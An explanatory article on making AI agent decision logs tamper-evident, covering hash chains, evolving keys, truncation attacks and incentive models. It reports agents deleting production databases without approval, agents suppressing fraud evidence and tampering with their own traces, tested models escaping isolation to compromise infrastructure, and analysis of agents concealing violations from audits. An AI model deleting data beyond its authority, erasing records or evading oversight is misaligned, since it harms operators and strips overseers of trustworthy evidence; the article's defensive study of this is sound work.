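# Redundant and tamper-evident records of AI agent decisions

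## What does it mean for a missing record to be visible?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by using tools to run commands, query databases, send messages, make payments and hand work to other agents. Most agent systems keep a log of these steps. Engineers use the log for debugging, and after an accident it may be the only account of what the agent did and who allowed it. Somebody may then have a reason to change the log or delete part of it. Tamper-evident logging, a branch of computer security, lets a reader detect that an entry has been changed or deleted. Methods from data storage let the reader recover lost entries, and both sets of methods are decades older than AI agents.

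On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, through a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Nine months earlier, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should have been changing anything (Fortune, 2025). *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses the Replit case as its first scenario and lists what an investigation has to establish: which tool call ran, which guardrail (an automatic policy check) evaluated it, and whether a human approved it. Users notice within minutes that a database is gone,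 but the loss of one log entry can go unnoticed indefinitely, even though the investigation may fail without it.

The operator is the organisation or person that runs the agent and usually its storage. The recorder is the component that captures entries and adds them to the audit trail, the ordered collection that the operator keeps for later examination. The auditor is whoever checks the trail without having to trust the operator. A trail is tamper-evident if the auditor can detect a change or removal, even if nobody could prevent or undo it.

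### What a decision record contains

A decision record is one stored entry about one step. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype recorder whose decision records have eight fields. The first holds the action the model proposed, as a tool name with its arguments. The second holds the policy check (which guardrail evaluated the proposal, its verdict, and the policy version), and the third holds the human approval (who approved, what prompt that person saw, and when). The execution field holds the exact command that ran, and the effects field holds what changed as a result. Two more fields cover the documents and the code the agent relied on. The last covers delegation, meaning which agent requested the step and how much authority it passed on.

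Records need separate fields for the proposed and executed actions because a retry, or software between the model and the tool, can change the arguments, so that the machine runs a different command from the one the human approved. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires records to include the complete chain of delegation, from the original requester to the last agent, and the policy clauses that produced the decision. It also forbids edits, so anyone correcting a record must add a new one that refers to the old. This makes the auditor's work much easier, because there is then no innocent explanation for an altered record.

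A record can exist and still lack the details needed to judge an action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry that shows a database call without the query or the returned data, and calls such an action covered but not recoverable. It also proves that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry has, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other entries there are. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a bare list of actions and times cannot settle whether a human was able to intervene, because that depends on whether somebody had the authority to stop the agent and enough time to use it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out a similar gap in one current draft standard on agent identity, whose seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments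 such as the recipient of an email.

Proposals differ on how much of the model's reasoning belongs in the record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log reasoning traces, including rejected plans. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave traces out, arguing that they differ between models and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that contracts may forbid logging them. The choice matters little for tamper evidence, because the same methods protect whatever the recorder writes.

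### A run with eight records

In an invented example close to the real cases, an engineer asks an agent to free space on a database server, and the recorder writes eight decision records.

| Record | Step |
|---|---|
| r1 | The engineer assigns the task and delegates the right to delete temporary tables |
| r2 | The agent lists the tables and their sizes |
| r3 | The agent reads an internal page that describes an old bookings table as unused |
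| r4 | The agent tries to copy the bookings table to an archive, and the copy fails |
| r5 | The agent decides to delete the bookings table; the policy check returns "ask a human"; the approval field is empty; the command runs and the table is gone |
| r6 | The agent measures the free space |
| r7 | The agent restarts a reporting service that has begun to fail |
| r8 | The agent reports the task as finished |

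*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) requires privileged tool calls and policy exceptions to be recorded, so an operator who followed it would have to write r5. But r5 is also the only record that shows a deletion outside the delegated authority and without approval. Without it, the other seven records still look like a plausible run in which an archive copy failed and the agent then checked the disk.

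### Four questions about a trail

Suppose the auditor receives seven records, r1 to r4 and r6 to r8. People tend to run four questions together at this point:

1. Did anyone change a record?
2. Did anyone remove one?
3. Can anyone restore the lost content?
4. Did the recorder ever write the record?

If somebody had instead filled r5's empty approval field with an engineer's name, all eight records would still be there, and counting them would not reveal the change. The simplest way to make a removal visible is to number the records in sequence, so that if r5 is deleted the auditor sees 4 followed by 6. But someone who can delete a row can often renumber the later ones, and deleting r5 and everything after it (a truncation) leaves no gap. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, combines sequence numbers with a hash chain, in which each row contains the hash of the row before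 it. Its verifier distinguishes a gap in the numbering from an altered row. A privileged user can still rewrite the whole table undetected unless an outside party holds an earlier hash.

Knowing that a record is missing is different from being able to restore it. An auditor may know for certain that r5 existed but be unable to read it. Even with a perfect copy of r5, the auditor may be unable to show that it was ever part of the trail.

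The fourth question is the hardest, and Zhao argues that no amount of cryptography on the log can settle it. An agent that takes only approved actions and logs them all produces the same log as one that takes those actions plus an unapproved one it doesn't log. Any check that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both cases, and a verdict of "every action had approval" would be wrong in the second. Hashes and signatures don't help, because they are computed from the same log. A record that neither the agent nor its team writes does help. In a case that Zhao constructed for teaching, the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact chain and contains three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. Zhao also cites a preprint in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log outside that system flagged all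 28.

So the seven records cannot show whether someone removed r5, the recorder never wrote it, or the agent never deleted the table. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run, such as an approval stage, and suggest that resolving it may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. They leave this as an open problem.

An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, lists four requirements for evidence: it must make omissions detectable, be captured at the time of execution, be tamper-evident, and be verifiable by outsiders without the operator's cooperation. These requirements cover the first, second and fourth questions. They don't include restoring missing records, which needs different mechanisms.

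### Hash, authentication code, signature, commitment

A **hash function** turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The *Cryptographic hash function* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, gives two properties that approved functions should have: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, or two inputs that produce the same output. The basic use, described in NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards*, is to store the hash of r5, compute it again later from the r5 on file, and compare the two values. If they match, r5 has not changed. This convinces anyone who trusts the stored hash. The hash doesn't show who wrote r5, and since anyone can compute a hash, an intruder who can overwrite both the record and the stored value can change r5 without being detected.

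A **message authentication code** closes that gap with a secret key. The recorder computes a tag from r5 and the key, and anyone with the same key can recompute the tag. An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid tag for a forged r5. However, the proof works only among key holders. An auditor who has the key could have made the tag too, so it is weak evidence in court. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* glossary entry describes this as a lack of non-repudiation, meaning that whoever wrote a message can still deny having written it.

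A **digital signature** uses two keys. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which is why NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) allows the recipient to use the signature as evidence to a third party. This works only if the private key stays secret. Even then, an operator who holds the key can rewrite r5 and sign the new version just as validly. If somebody deletes r5 together with its signature, the other seven signatures still verify. Separate authentication codes on each record have the same weakness.

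A **commitment** fixes a value now and reveals it later. To commit to r5, the recorder draws a random string R, computes C = H(R ‖ r5), where H is a hash function and ‖ means "joined to", and gives C to an outside party. In a dispute, the operator reveals R and r5, and the outside party recomputes C. The operator cannot substitute another record, because that would take two inputs with the same hash. The random string keeps C from disclosing anything useful about r5. Without it, if the approver's name were the only unknown in r5, anyone with a staff list could hash each possible record and see which one matched C. Once r5 is revealed, the outside party knows that the operator had settled on this exact content by the time C arrived, which a signature alone does not establish. A single commitment can also cover a whole trail, and a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, is an efficient way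 to build one.

The table below compares the techniques on the four questions. The last row assumes that the database server keeps its own log of the commands it receives, and that this log is administered separately.

| Technique | Changed? | Removed? | Restorable? | Ever written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on each record | Yes, unless the key holder did it | No | No | No |
| Hash of every record, held outside | Yes | Yes | No | No |
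| Operator's own backup | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if older than the loss | No |
| Database server's own log | Where the contents overlap | Only that something is missing | In part | Yes, for database commands |

Even in the last row, the server's log would show only that a command deleted the bookings table, and that the trail should therefore contain an entry for it. The log would not show the policy check, the empty approval field, or whether r5 was removed or the recorder never wrote it.

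### Preventing, exposing and repairing a deletion

Prevention means that an attempt to delete a record fails. Operators try to achieve this with permissions, confirmation steps and write-once storage, which accepts new data but does not allow old data to be erased. PocketOS had too few of these protections. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the company's founder complains that the cloud provider's interface let one call wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, and that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach across environments. Prevention alone also leaves no trace when it fails. If an administrator switches the lock off, deletes r5 and switches the lock back on, the trail looks untouched.

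In practice, it is easy to confuse whether a log can be verified with whether its records survive. Nian and colleagues rank log integrity from no protection, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures. This ranking makes sense as a measure of what an outsider can verify. It works less well as a measure of what survives, because append-only storage is supposed to prevent deletion, while a hash-chained file on an ordinary disk is as easy to delete as any other file.

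Repair means getting the content back. When an agent deleted the production database of the course platform DataTalks.Club, the cloud provider AWS restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The owner then added more backups in more places, daily restore tests and deletion protection. These are sensible ways to prevent and repair data loss, but they would do almost nothing to help an auditor tell whether the operator had removed an entry from a log.

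Suppose last night's backup holds r1 to r8 and the live trail lacks r5. Restoring r5 takes a minute, but someone first has to compare the two, and backup software doesn't normally flag a missing row. If the backup ran after the deletion, it contains only the other seven records, and once the operator's routine overwrites the older backups, no copy of r5 remains. Even if someone makes the comparison, the auditor has two versions from the same operator and no way to tell which is right. The operator can claim that r5 was left over from a test or that someone inserted it into the backup. An independently administered backup with a reliable date would be much better evidence, but it would give an outsider the full content of the records. The backups also have to survive, and at PocketOS they were on the same volume as the live data.

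By contrast, a hash can show which record is missing but not what it said. Suppose an outside party received the hashes of all eight records on the day of the run, and the operator now produces seven records, none of which matches the fifth hash. The outside party can tell that the fifth record is missing without relying much on the operator's explanations. But they can't recover the record from its hash, which is only 32 bytes and can't be reversed. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this among the limits of their own system, since the published commitment shows only that a log existed if the stored contents are lost and no other copy exists. *aiAuthZ* makes use of the same property by deliberately erasing old, sensitive contents and keeping the hashes, so that the fact and outcome of each decision stay provable.

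With the outside hash, the auditor can settle the dispute over r5 by hashing the copy from last night's backup and comparing the results. A match proves that the copy is identical to the original, and the same test would work on a copy from an engineer's laptop or an old email. Erasure codes, which spread data over fragments so that a subset of them restores the whole, need less storage than full copies, but the restored record needs the same kind of check. The check fails if the person who removes r5 can also change the stored hashes, because they can leave seven records with seven matching hashes, and nothing will appear to be missing.

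## Who might remove records, and what can each of them reach?

Calling a trail tamper-evident means little without saying who might attack it and whether they can reach the stored hashes as well as the records. Much depends on the custodian, a party that holds a copy of the records, a fragment of them or just their hashes, on systems run separately from the operator's. The table below assumes that the agent, the recorder and the trail share one machine (the host) and that one custodian holds hashes of the records.

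| Who | Can read | Can write | Can delete | Can sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operator | Everything it stores | Anything on its own systems, including wrong settings and incomplete records | Any record or backup it administers | With all its keys, but it isn't trying to cover anything up |
| Agent with ordinary user rights | Whatever its account can open | Files its account can change, and false statements to the recorder | Files its account can delete, which may include the trail | Only through the recorder, unless its account can open the key |
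| Agent or intruder with full control of the host | Everything on the host, including keys in use | Any file or program on the host, including the recorder | Everything on the host, and outside copies if the host holds credentials that can delete them | With any key still on the host |
| Dishonest operator | Everything on all its systems | Any record, or a complete replacement trail | Every copy it administers | With all its keys, including old ones it kept |
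| Operator colluding with the custodian | The same, plus what the custodian holds | The same, plus the custodian's copies and hashes | The same, plus the custodian's copies and hashes | With the keys of both |

An agent with ordinary user rights can delete r5, along with the rest of the trail, if the recorder runs under the same account as the agent. Running the recorder under a separate account prevents this, but the agent can still send it false statements, such as that an engineer approved the deletion, and the recorder will sign them like any other entry. An agent with full control of the host can replace the recorder.

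An agent can remove records without having a motive of its own. The agent in r3 read an internal page, and anyone able to edit that page could have planted instructions there. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which a malicious instruction in a retrieved document passes through several reasoning steps before it triggers a harmful tool call. An outsider who plants instructions this way can reach whatever the agent can, which is why agents and intruders share a row in the table.

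A dishonest operator is harder to deal with, because it owns the machines and the keys. It can produce a fresh trail of seven records with correct numbering, hashes and signatures. It may not even need a willing employee, since an AI agent might do the work. *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) tested 16 models in simulations, and most agents suppressed evidence of fraud and harm for the sake of the company's profit. The custodian's hashes would still not match the new trail. If the custodian joins in, that protection is lost too, and the two can show different auditors different versions of the log (a split view). The tampering could then be detected only with records from another custodian who refused to take part, or with a copy that an auditor took earlier.

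### Records lost by carelessness

Two well-documented losses happened at Microsoft, and neither required an attack on a log. In the first, a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents disrupted the upload of log data to its logging platform between 2 and 19 September 2024, according to a customer notice quoted by Business Insider. (A monitoring agent here is an ordinary program that collects logs, not an AI agent.) John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice-president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had rolled back a service change and informed all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two who had lost data and heard nothing. According to the security company Mitiga, Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September, and some services had missing logs until 3 October.

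The services kept running, so customers had no outward sign that anything was wrong. The lost logs could have included sign-ins and traces of break-ins. A hash chain that a customer built from the logs as they arrived would have passed every check, because the missing events never entered it. Sequence numbers would have revealed the gap only if the source had assigned them before the upload.

The second loss involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions about a company's documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system logs these interactions automatically. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who was testing a product that relied on those logs, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the audit log showing that Copilot had opened the file. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that the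 gap appeared when a user asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it. An employee could therefore cause the gap by accident, or on purpose before leaving for a competitor.

Accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* reports an empty entry. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) places the gap in the contents of audit events for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document store. The last two accounts are consistent with an entry that existed but didn't identify the file. In that case, counting the entries or checking their hashes would have found nothing wrong. Nian and colleagues would call such an access covered but not recoverable.

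Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a fix for 17 August. It did not issue a CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track a vulnerability, and on 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to tell customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, had reported the same gap a year earlier. The fix helped with new records, but without Korman's post, customers would have had little reason to doubt their old ones.

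Carelessness is in one respect the easiest of the five cases, because an operator that deletes r5 by mistake doesn't renumber the other records or compute new hashes, so even a simple check will find the gap. But a careless operator can also lose the keys, overwrite the backups, or misconfigure the recorder so that it misses events. Once the operator discovers the loss, it may prefer not to tell anyone. An outside hash is useful because the auditor doesn't have to wait for the operator to disclose the loss.

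### Agents that can reach their own records

Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* that nine of the ten coding agents they examined could alter the local records of their own sessions when the agents had full access to the machine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models running with reduced safeguards in the company's security tests got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

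An agent's row in the table can therefore change during a run. It may start with ordinary user rights and end with full control of the host, or of another machine the operator thought it couldn't reach. Most agents will never try this, but for a capable agent, it seems wiser to decide where to keep the audit trail based on what the agent could plausibly gain access to than on its initial permissions.

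### Why more audits can lead to better concealment

Someone who can alter a record still needs a reason to do it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models this incentive as a game between a provider and an agent. The provider writes the agent's training objective, including the size of the penalties, and commits to auditing runs at random. The agent understands these rules and chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much to conceal it, and concealment normally reduces its payoff. Some types of agent gain more from a violation than others.

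In simplified form, a violation is worth this much to the agent, compared with behaving properly:

g − c − a × q × S

Here g is the gain from the violation, c is the cost of concealing it, a is the share of runs that the provider audits, q is the chance that an audit still finds the evidence, and S is the penalty. The agent complies if no violation, open or concealed, is worth more than zero.

In an invented example, the penalty is 10 and an audit finds an unconcealed violation 90% of the time. Concealment lowers that chance to 20% but reduces the agent's gain by 2. Agent A gains 2 from a violation and agent B gains 4.

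| | Audits of 20% of runs | Audits of 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Violates openly, caught 18% of the time | Complies |
| Agent B | Violates openly, caught 18% of the time | Violates and conceals, caught 10% of the time |

When the provider audits 20% of runs, concealment saves an agent 1.4 in expected penalties, which is less than it costs, so neither agent conceals its violations. At 50%, concealment would save 3.5. Agent A stops violating, because a violation is no longer worthwhile with or without concealment. Agent B still gains from a violation if it conceals it. The extra audits have removed half of the violations, but the provider now catches the other half less often than before. Anyone who watched only the catch rate could misread this as a sign that the audits had failed or that agent B had mostly stopped. Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing can increase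 the harm to third parties from an agent that continues to violate.

The traditional answer in the economics of crime is to combine rare inspections with severe penalties. People's limited wealth limits how much they can be penalized, but a provider can write almost any penalty into a training objective. With a penalty of 200 in the example, auditing 5% of runs is just enough to remove agent B's profit. Gans and Holden prove that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions: the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot find out before acting whether the provider will audit it, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. The second condition matters most when audits are rare, because an agent that can learn which 5% of runs the provider will check can misbehave in the other 95%.

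Storage can affect only the first condition. If agent B could erase all the evidence at a cost of 2, q would be zero and the violation would be worth 2 to it, whatever the penalty and however frequent the audits. If the agent in the example run can delete r5 without trace, more audits of the trail won't help. With a hash of r5 held outside, an audit finds a gap, but this deters the agent only if the gap itself leads to a penalty. If the operator's logs lose records every month for innocent reasons such as carelessness, a missing r5 is weak evidence of tampering, and a provider that penalises every gap will often penalise an agent that did nothing wrong.

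All of this is a theoretical prediction, not a measurement of how deployed agents behave. Gans and Holden note that a nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its actions, and that an agent may give up nothing by concealing its actions if it uses the provider's resources to do so. Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions, which supports the logic but doesn't test it on real agents. In a model of the July incident, *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) finds that a more credible check on how an agent obtained its answer gives the agent a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) finds that training alone can have a similar effect. Penalising detected cheating can select for concealed cheating when the burden of concealment is smaller than the penalty it avoids and concealed cheating earns more reward than honest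 work.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a stated threat of review deterred one of the study's registered models, while a one-sentence statement of the rule worked in all of them. These results are hard to reconcile with an agent that mainly calculates its chance of getting caught. The models also differed widely in openness. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 84% of the episodes in which it cheated, and Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. But the agents could not reach their logs, so the experiment doesn't test whether more audits lead to more tampering.

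The July incident fits the model better, though it is a weak test because it also motivated the paper. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and looked for ways to defeat it. Gans and Holden conclude that no attempt they know of succeeded in altering the evidence of the main violation. In their analysis, the problem was the incentives. Disqualification could take away no more than the credit for the task, and OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any of its models. An agent that could not earn the credit honestly lost nothing if it was caught cheating. Gans and Holden therefore suggest giving credit for stopping, which lowers the net gain from a violation.

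An operator who rents a model usually can't use most of these remedies, because someone else set the training objective. But the operator can store the evidence where the agent can't erase it.

### The point of compromise

Suppose an intruder takes full control of the host after the recorder has finished r5 and before it starts r6. Schneier and Kelsey analyze this situation in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, where an untrusted machine writes the log and occasionally contacts a trusted one. After the takeover, the intruder controls what the untrusted machine writes, so nothing can guarantee that r6, r7 and r8 are true. Their signatures may well be valid, since the intruder has the current key. But the recorder wrote r1 to r5 before it was compromised, and with the right preparation the intruder cannot change or delete those records without the trusted machine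 detecting it at the next contact.

The intruder can still delete records. Schneier and Kelsey say that cryptography cannot prevent this, and they point to write-once disks and paper printouts instead. The trusted machine can detect that records are missing, but it cannot determine whether the host did something forbidden or something legitimate whose record is now gone. If the host never makes contact again, the trusted machine has no log to check.

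Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt the same boundary for AI agents. After the compromise, their attacker can edit, delete or reorder records, or show different histories to different auditors. Their system works only if at least one of three things is true: the published hashes stay available and unchanged, the attacker has not compromised the verifiers' keys or any outside monitoring, or a copy of the raw log left the host before the compromise.

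How much of the earlier trail is safe depends partly on how often the host sends hashes or records elsewhere. If the custodian received a hash after r4 and expects the next one after r8, an intruder who arrives after r5 can delete r5 without contradicting anything the custodian holds. Sending a hash after every record would prevent this, as would having the recorder replace its key after each record and destroy the old one. Schneier and Kelsey treat the frequency of contact as an engineering choice. They say an operator who expects a compromise every minute should send records at least once or twice a minute, and one with a fast, reliable and permanent connection should send each record as it is written.

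Schneier and Kelsey considered a machine that normally works as intended until somebody takes it over. A coding agent with full control of its host has that control from the first record, r1. If the agent sets out to hide something, or somebody has planted instructions in its task, the host is compromised before r1 and no part of the local trail is safe. If the recorder were on a separate machine, the agent would first have to break into that machine, and the records written before then could be protected.

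A dishonest operator counts as compromised from the moment it decides to deceive. If it decides to hide r5 only after the bookings table is gone, it can't take back a hash that the custodian already holds. But if it planned the deception before the run, it can send the custodian hashes of false records from the start, and the custodian can't tell that the records are false.

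## How do hash chains and evolving keys expose a change?

A recorder can build a hash chain as it writes, without any outside help. For each new record, it joins the previous hash to the record and hashes the two together:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i))

The chain starts from a fixed value h(0), such as a row of zeros, and the recorder stores each h(i) next to its record. In the example run, h(8) depends on r8 and h(7), h(7) depends on r7 and h(6), and so on back to r1. So h(8), which is only 32 bytes long, depends on every character of all eight records.

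To check the trail, the auditor starts at r1, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. The result depends on how thorough the tampering was:

| What somebody does to the trail | First mismatch |
|---|---|
| Fills in r5's empty approval field | At r5 |
| Does the same and corrects h(5) | At r6, because the stored h(6) depends on the old h(5) |
| Deletes r5 with its hash | At r6, because h(4) now comes directly before it |
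| Edits or deletes r5 and recomputes every later hash | None |
| Deletes r5 and everything after it | None |

Recomputing the later hashes takes almost no effort, because the hash function is public and needs no key. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening the genomes that AI agents design, describes this weakness in its own hash-chained log. The chain reveals accidental corruption and tampering by people without special privileges, but anyone with administrative control can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the hashes that follow.

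If the custodian already holds h(8), the intruder can't hide a change by recomputing the chain, because the new chain ends in a different value. One hash takes less space to store and less data to send than eight, but if the intruder has rewritten the whole chain, it shows the auditor only that something in the trail has changed. If a backup contains a possible r5, the auditor can put it back in fifth place and recompute the chain. If the result is h(8), all eight records are original.

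Operators with several hosts can get some of this protection without a custodian. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly exchange their latest chain hashes and log the ones they receive. An intruder on one host would then have to rewrite the logs on the others too. This won't stop a dishonest operator, who controls all the hosts.

A hash stored outside the host protects only the records that existed when the host sent it. Evolving keys are meant to protect the records written between one such hash and the next.

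### Keys that the recorder destroys

The recorder could tag each record with a message authentication code, so that nobody can recompute the tags without a secret key. But the key has to be on the host for the recorder to use it, and an intruder with full control of the host can take it. The recorder can get around this by replacing the key after every record:

k(i+1) = PRF(k(i), constant)

A PRF, or pseudorandom function, produces output that anyone with the key can compute but that looks random to everyone else. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the output. The constant is a fixed label. Schneier and Kelsey use an ordinary hash function for this step, with "Increment Hash" as the label.

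Before the run, the recorder and the auditor agree on k(1). The recorder writes r1, computes the chain hash h(1) and tags it with k(1). It then computes k(2) and permanently erases k(1). It does the same for r2 with k(2), and so on.

Suppose an intruder takes over the host after r5. The only key there is k(6), from which the intruder can compute k(7) and k(8) but not k(5). An edited r5 would need a new tag made with k(5). If the intruder deletes r5 instead, r6 moves into fifth place, and its tag fails when the auditor checks it with k(5). This property, called forward integrity, means that someone who steals the current key cannot forge or alter earlier records unnoticed.

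In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with the first definition, in a 1997 technical report. In Bellare and Yee's design, the key changes at the end of each time period. The recorder numbers the records within a period and ends with an entry stating their total. Schneier and Kelsey published their version in 1998, followed by a journal article, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. Their recorder changes the key after every record, which exposes fewer records to an intruder. If r1 to r5 all fell within one of Bellare and Yee's periods, an intruder who arrived after r5 but before the key changed would have the key to all five. In Schneier and Kelsey's version, only the latest record is at risk, and only until the recorder replaces its key.

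The auditor has to keep k(1), because all the other keys come from it and the host no longer has it. If the auditor loses k(1), nobody can check the tags, and an intruder who obtains it can forge every tag. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) lists as a practical drawback that checking a record late in the log means deriving all the earlier keys first. This is a minor problem on a modern server. Hoang, Wu and Yuan report in *Faster Yet Safer* that their system QuickLog verifies a 256-byte record in 73 nanoseconds, so a million records would take less than a tenth of a second.

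More importantly, the recorder must actually erase the old keys, which Schneier and Kelsey assume it can do. If someone takes a snapshot of the host's memory while the recorder is writing r3, the snapshot may contain k(3), and anyone who finds that key can forge r3 and every later record.

The same keys can keep the records confidential. Schneier and Kelsey derive a separate encryption key for each record from k(i), so an intruder can't read the records written before the takeover. A trusted machine can give a reader the encryption keys for selected records, and the reader can't use them to alter anything. This is useful for decision records, which may contain customers' data or the text of emails.

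Ma and Tsudik found that an auditor who checks only the last tag can miss a change. Schneier and Kelsey treat a valid tag on the last chain hash as proof that all the earlier records are intact, since that hash depends on them. But an intruder who takes over the host after r5 is logged can edit r5, recompute the chain from h(5) onward and tag h(6), h(7) and h(8) with keys now available on the host. The last tag is then valid, but the old tag on h(5) no longer matches. The auditor needs to check every tag, including those from before the takeover, to detect the edit.

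### When the end of the trail is missing

Suppose the intruder deletes r5 through r8. The remaining four records still have correct hashes and valid tags, because they are unchanged. Every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* points out, so the auditor cannot distinguish a truncated trail from a short one. Truncation is also the obvious thing for someone who has just broken in to try, since the most recent records are the incriminating ones.

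Schneier and Kelsey's remedy is to have the recorder write a special closing record and then erase its last key. An intruder can't move this record forward to follow r4, because its tag would have to be made with k(5). They also have the host register each new log with the trusted machine, so that nobody can delete the entire file and pretend it never existed. This works for a run that has ended properly, but a run in progress has no closing record yet, and a run whose host has crashed may never get one. Ma and Tsudik therefore class the scheme as vulnerable to truncation.

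An auditor who knows how many records to expect can detect truncation. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on controls for autonomous agents, describes checkpoints that authenticate the log's length as well as its latest hash, so a log shorter than the length in the last checkpoint fails the check. Records written since that checkpoint can still be removed unnoticed, but there are few of them because the system creates a checkpoint on every iteration of the agent's loop. The auditor needs to have kept the latest checkpoint, because an older one would also match a log cut back to the point when it was created.

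Hoang and colleagues mention another method, in which the auditor asks the recorder to sign a known message just before an audit. If r5 to r8 are missing, this message will be the fifth record and need a tag made with k(5). The intruder can't make one. This method is simple and adds little overhead, but the auditor has to be able to contact the host.

### One tag for the whole trail

Ma and Tsudik's own solution is to replace the separate tags with a single aggregate tag. When the recorder writes record i, it computes that record's tag and folds it into the aggregate:

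T(i) = H(T(i−1) ‖ MAC(k(i), r(i)))

The host then erases the previous aggregate, the record's own tag and the key. After r8 it holds only T(8) and k(9). To pass off r1 to r4 as the complete trail, an intruder would need T(4). Nobody can work out T(4) from T(8), because the hash function can't be reversed, and computing it from scratch would require the first four keys, which the host has erased.

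Combining the tags also saves space, since the trail needs only one tag however long it gets. In practice, Ma and Tsudik keep two aggregates with different starting keys, giving one key to an ordinary verifier and the other to a trusted server. The verifier could use its key to forge a trail that other verifiers would accept, but the server would still detect the forgery.

The drawback is that the auditor can only check the trail as a whole. If somebody changes one word in r5, the auditor finds that the aggregate is wrong but can't tell which record is responsible. An auditor who wants to check only r3 has to process the entire trail. Keeping the individual tags as well would allow separate checks, but it would bring back the truncation problem. The folding step uses no secret, so an intruder who finds the tags of r1 to r4 can combine them into a valid T(4).

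Storing old aggregates unencrypted is even worse, because an intruder can then copy T(4). This can happen by accident if a backup made after r4 includes the aggregate tag along with the records. An intruder could then use the backup to present a convincing trail of four records. Ma and Tsudik mention an extension that lets the recorder keep individual tags safely. Nitro, a more recent system, encrypts the old aggregates instead.

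### The race to sign a record

All of these schemes assume that the recorder signs a record before an intruder can reach it. In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) showed that this assumption often fails on Linux. They studied logs of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system), for example to open a file. The kernel puts each log entry in a queue, and a separate program later collects and signs it. An intruder who gains full control while an entry is in the queue can change it before it is signed. According to Hoang and colleagues, this attack broke every existing secure logging system for Linux.

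In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tested working exploits for 15 recent Linux vulnerabilities. The three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds to gain full control and stop the logger. On a busy machine, the standard Linux logger auditd could be seconds behind. An agent that ran such an exploit could erase the evidence of how it gained control before the logger had signed anything.

Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings, which signs each entry inside the kernel before it enters the queue. To save time, it computes 200,000 keys in advance and keeps these 3.2 MB of secrets in memory. It also stores a separate, unencrypted tag for every entry, so an intruder can still truncate the log. Hoang and colleagues followed it with QuickLog and then QuickLog2, which keeps a single aggregate tag. QuickLog2 combines the tags with exclusive-or, a simple operation on bits, instead of hashing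 them together. The auditor can still detect a change in the order of the records because each one has its own key. QuickLog2 takes 205 nanoseconds to sign a 256-byte record, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings.

### Nitro

Nitro is designed to keep the speed of an aggregate tag while giving the auditor a better idea of where the tampering began. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) assumes an intruder who starts with limited rights and uses an exploit to gain full control, and can then change anything in memory or storage. The exploit itself produces log entries. There is enough time to sign those entries in the kernel immediately, before the intruder takes over, but not enough to send them to another program for signing.

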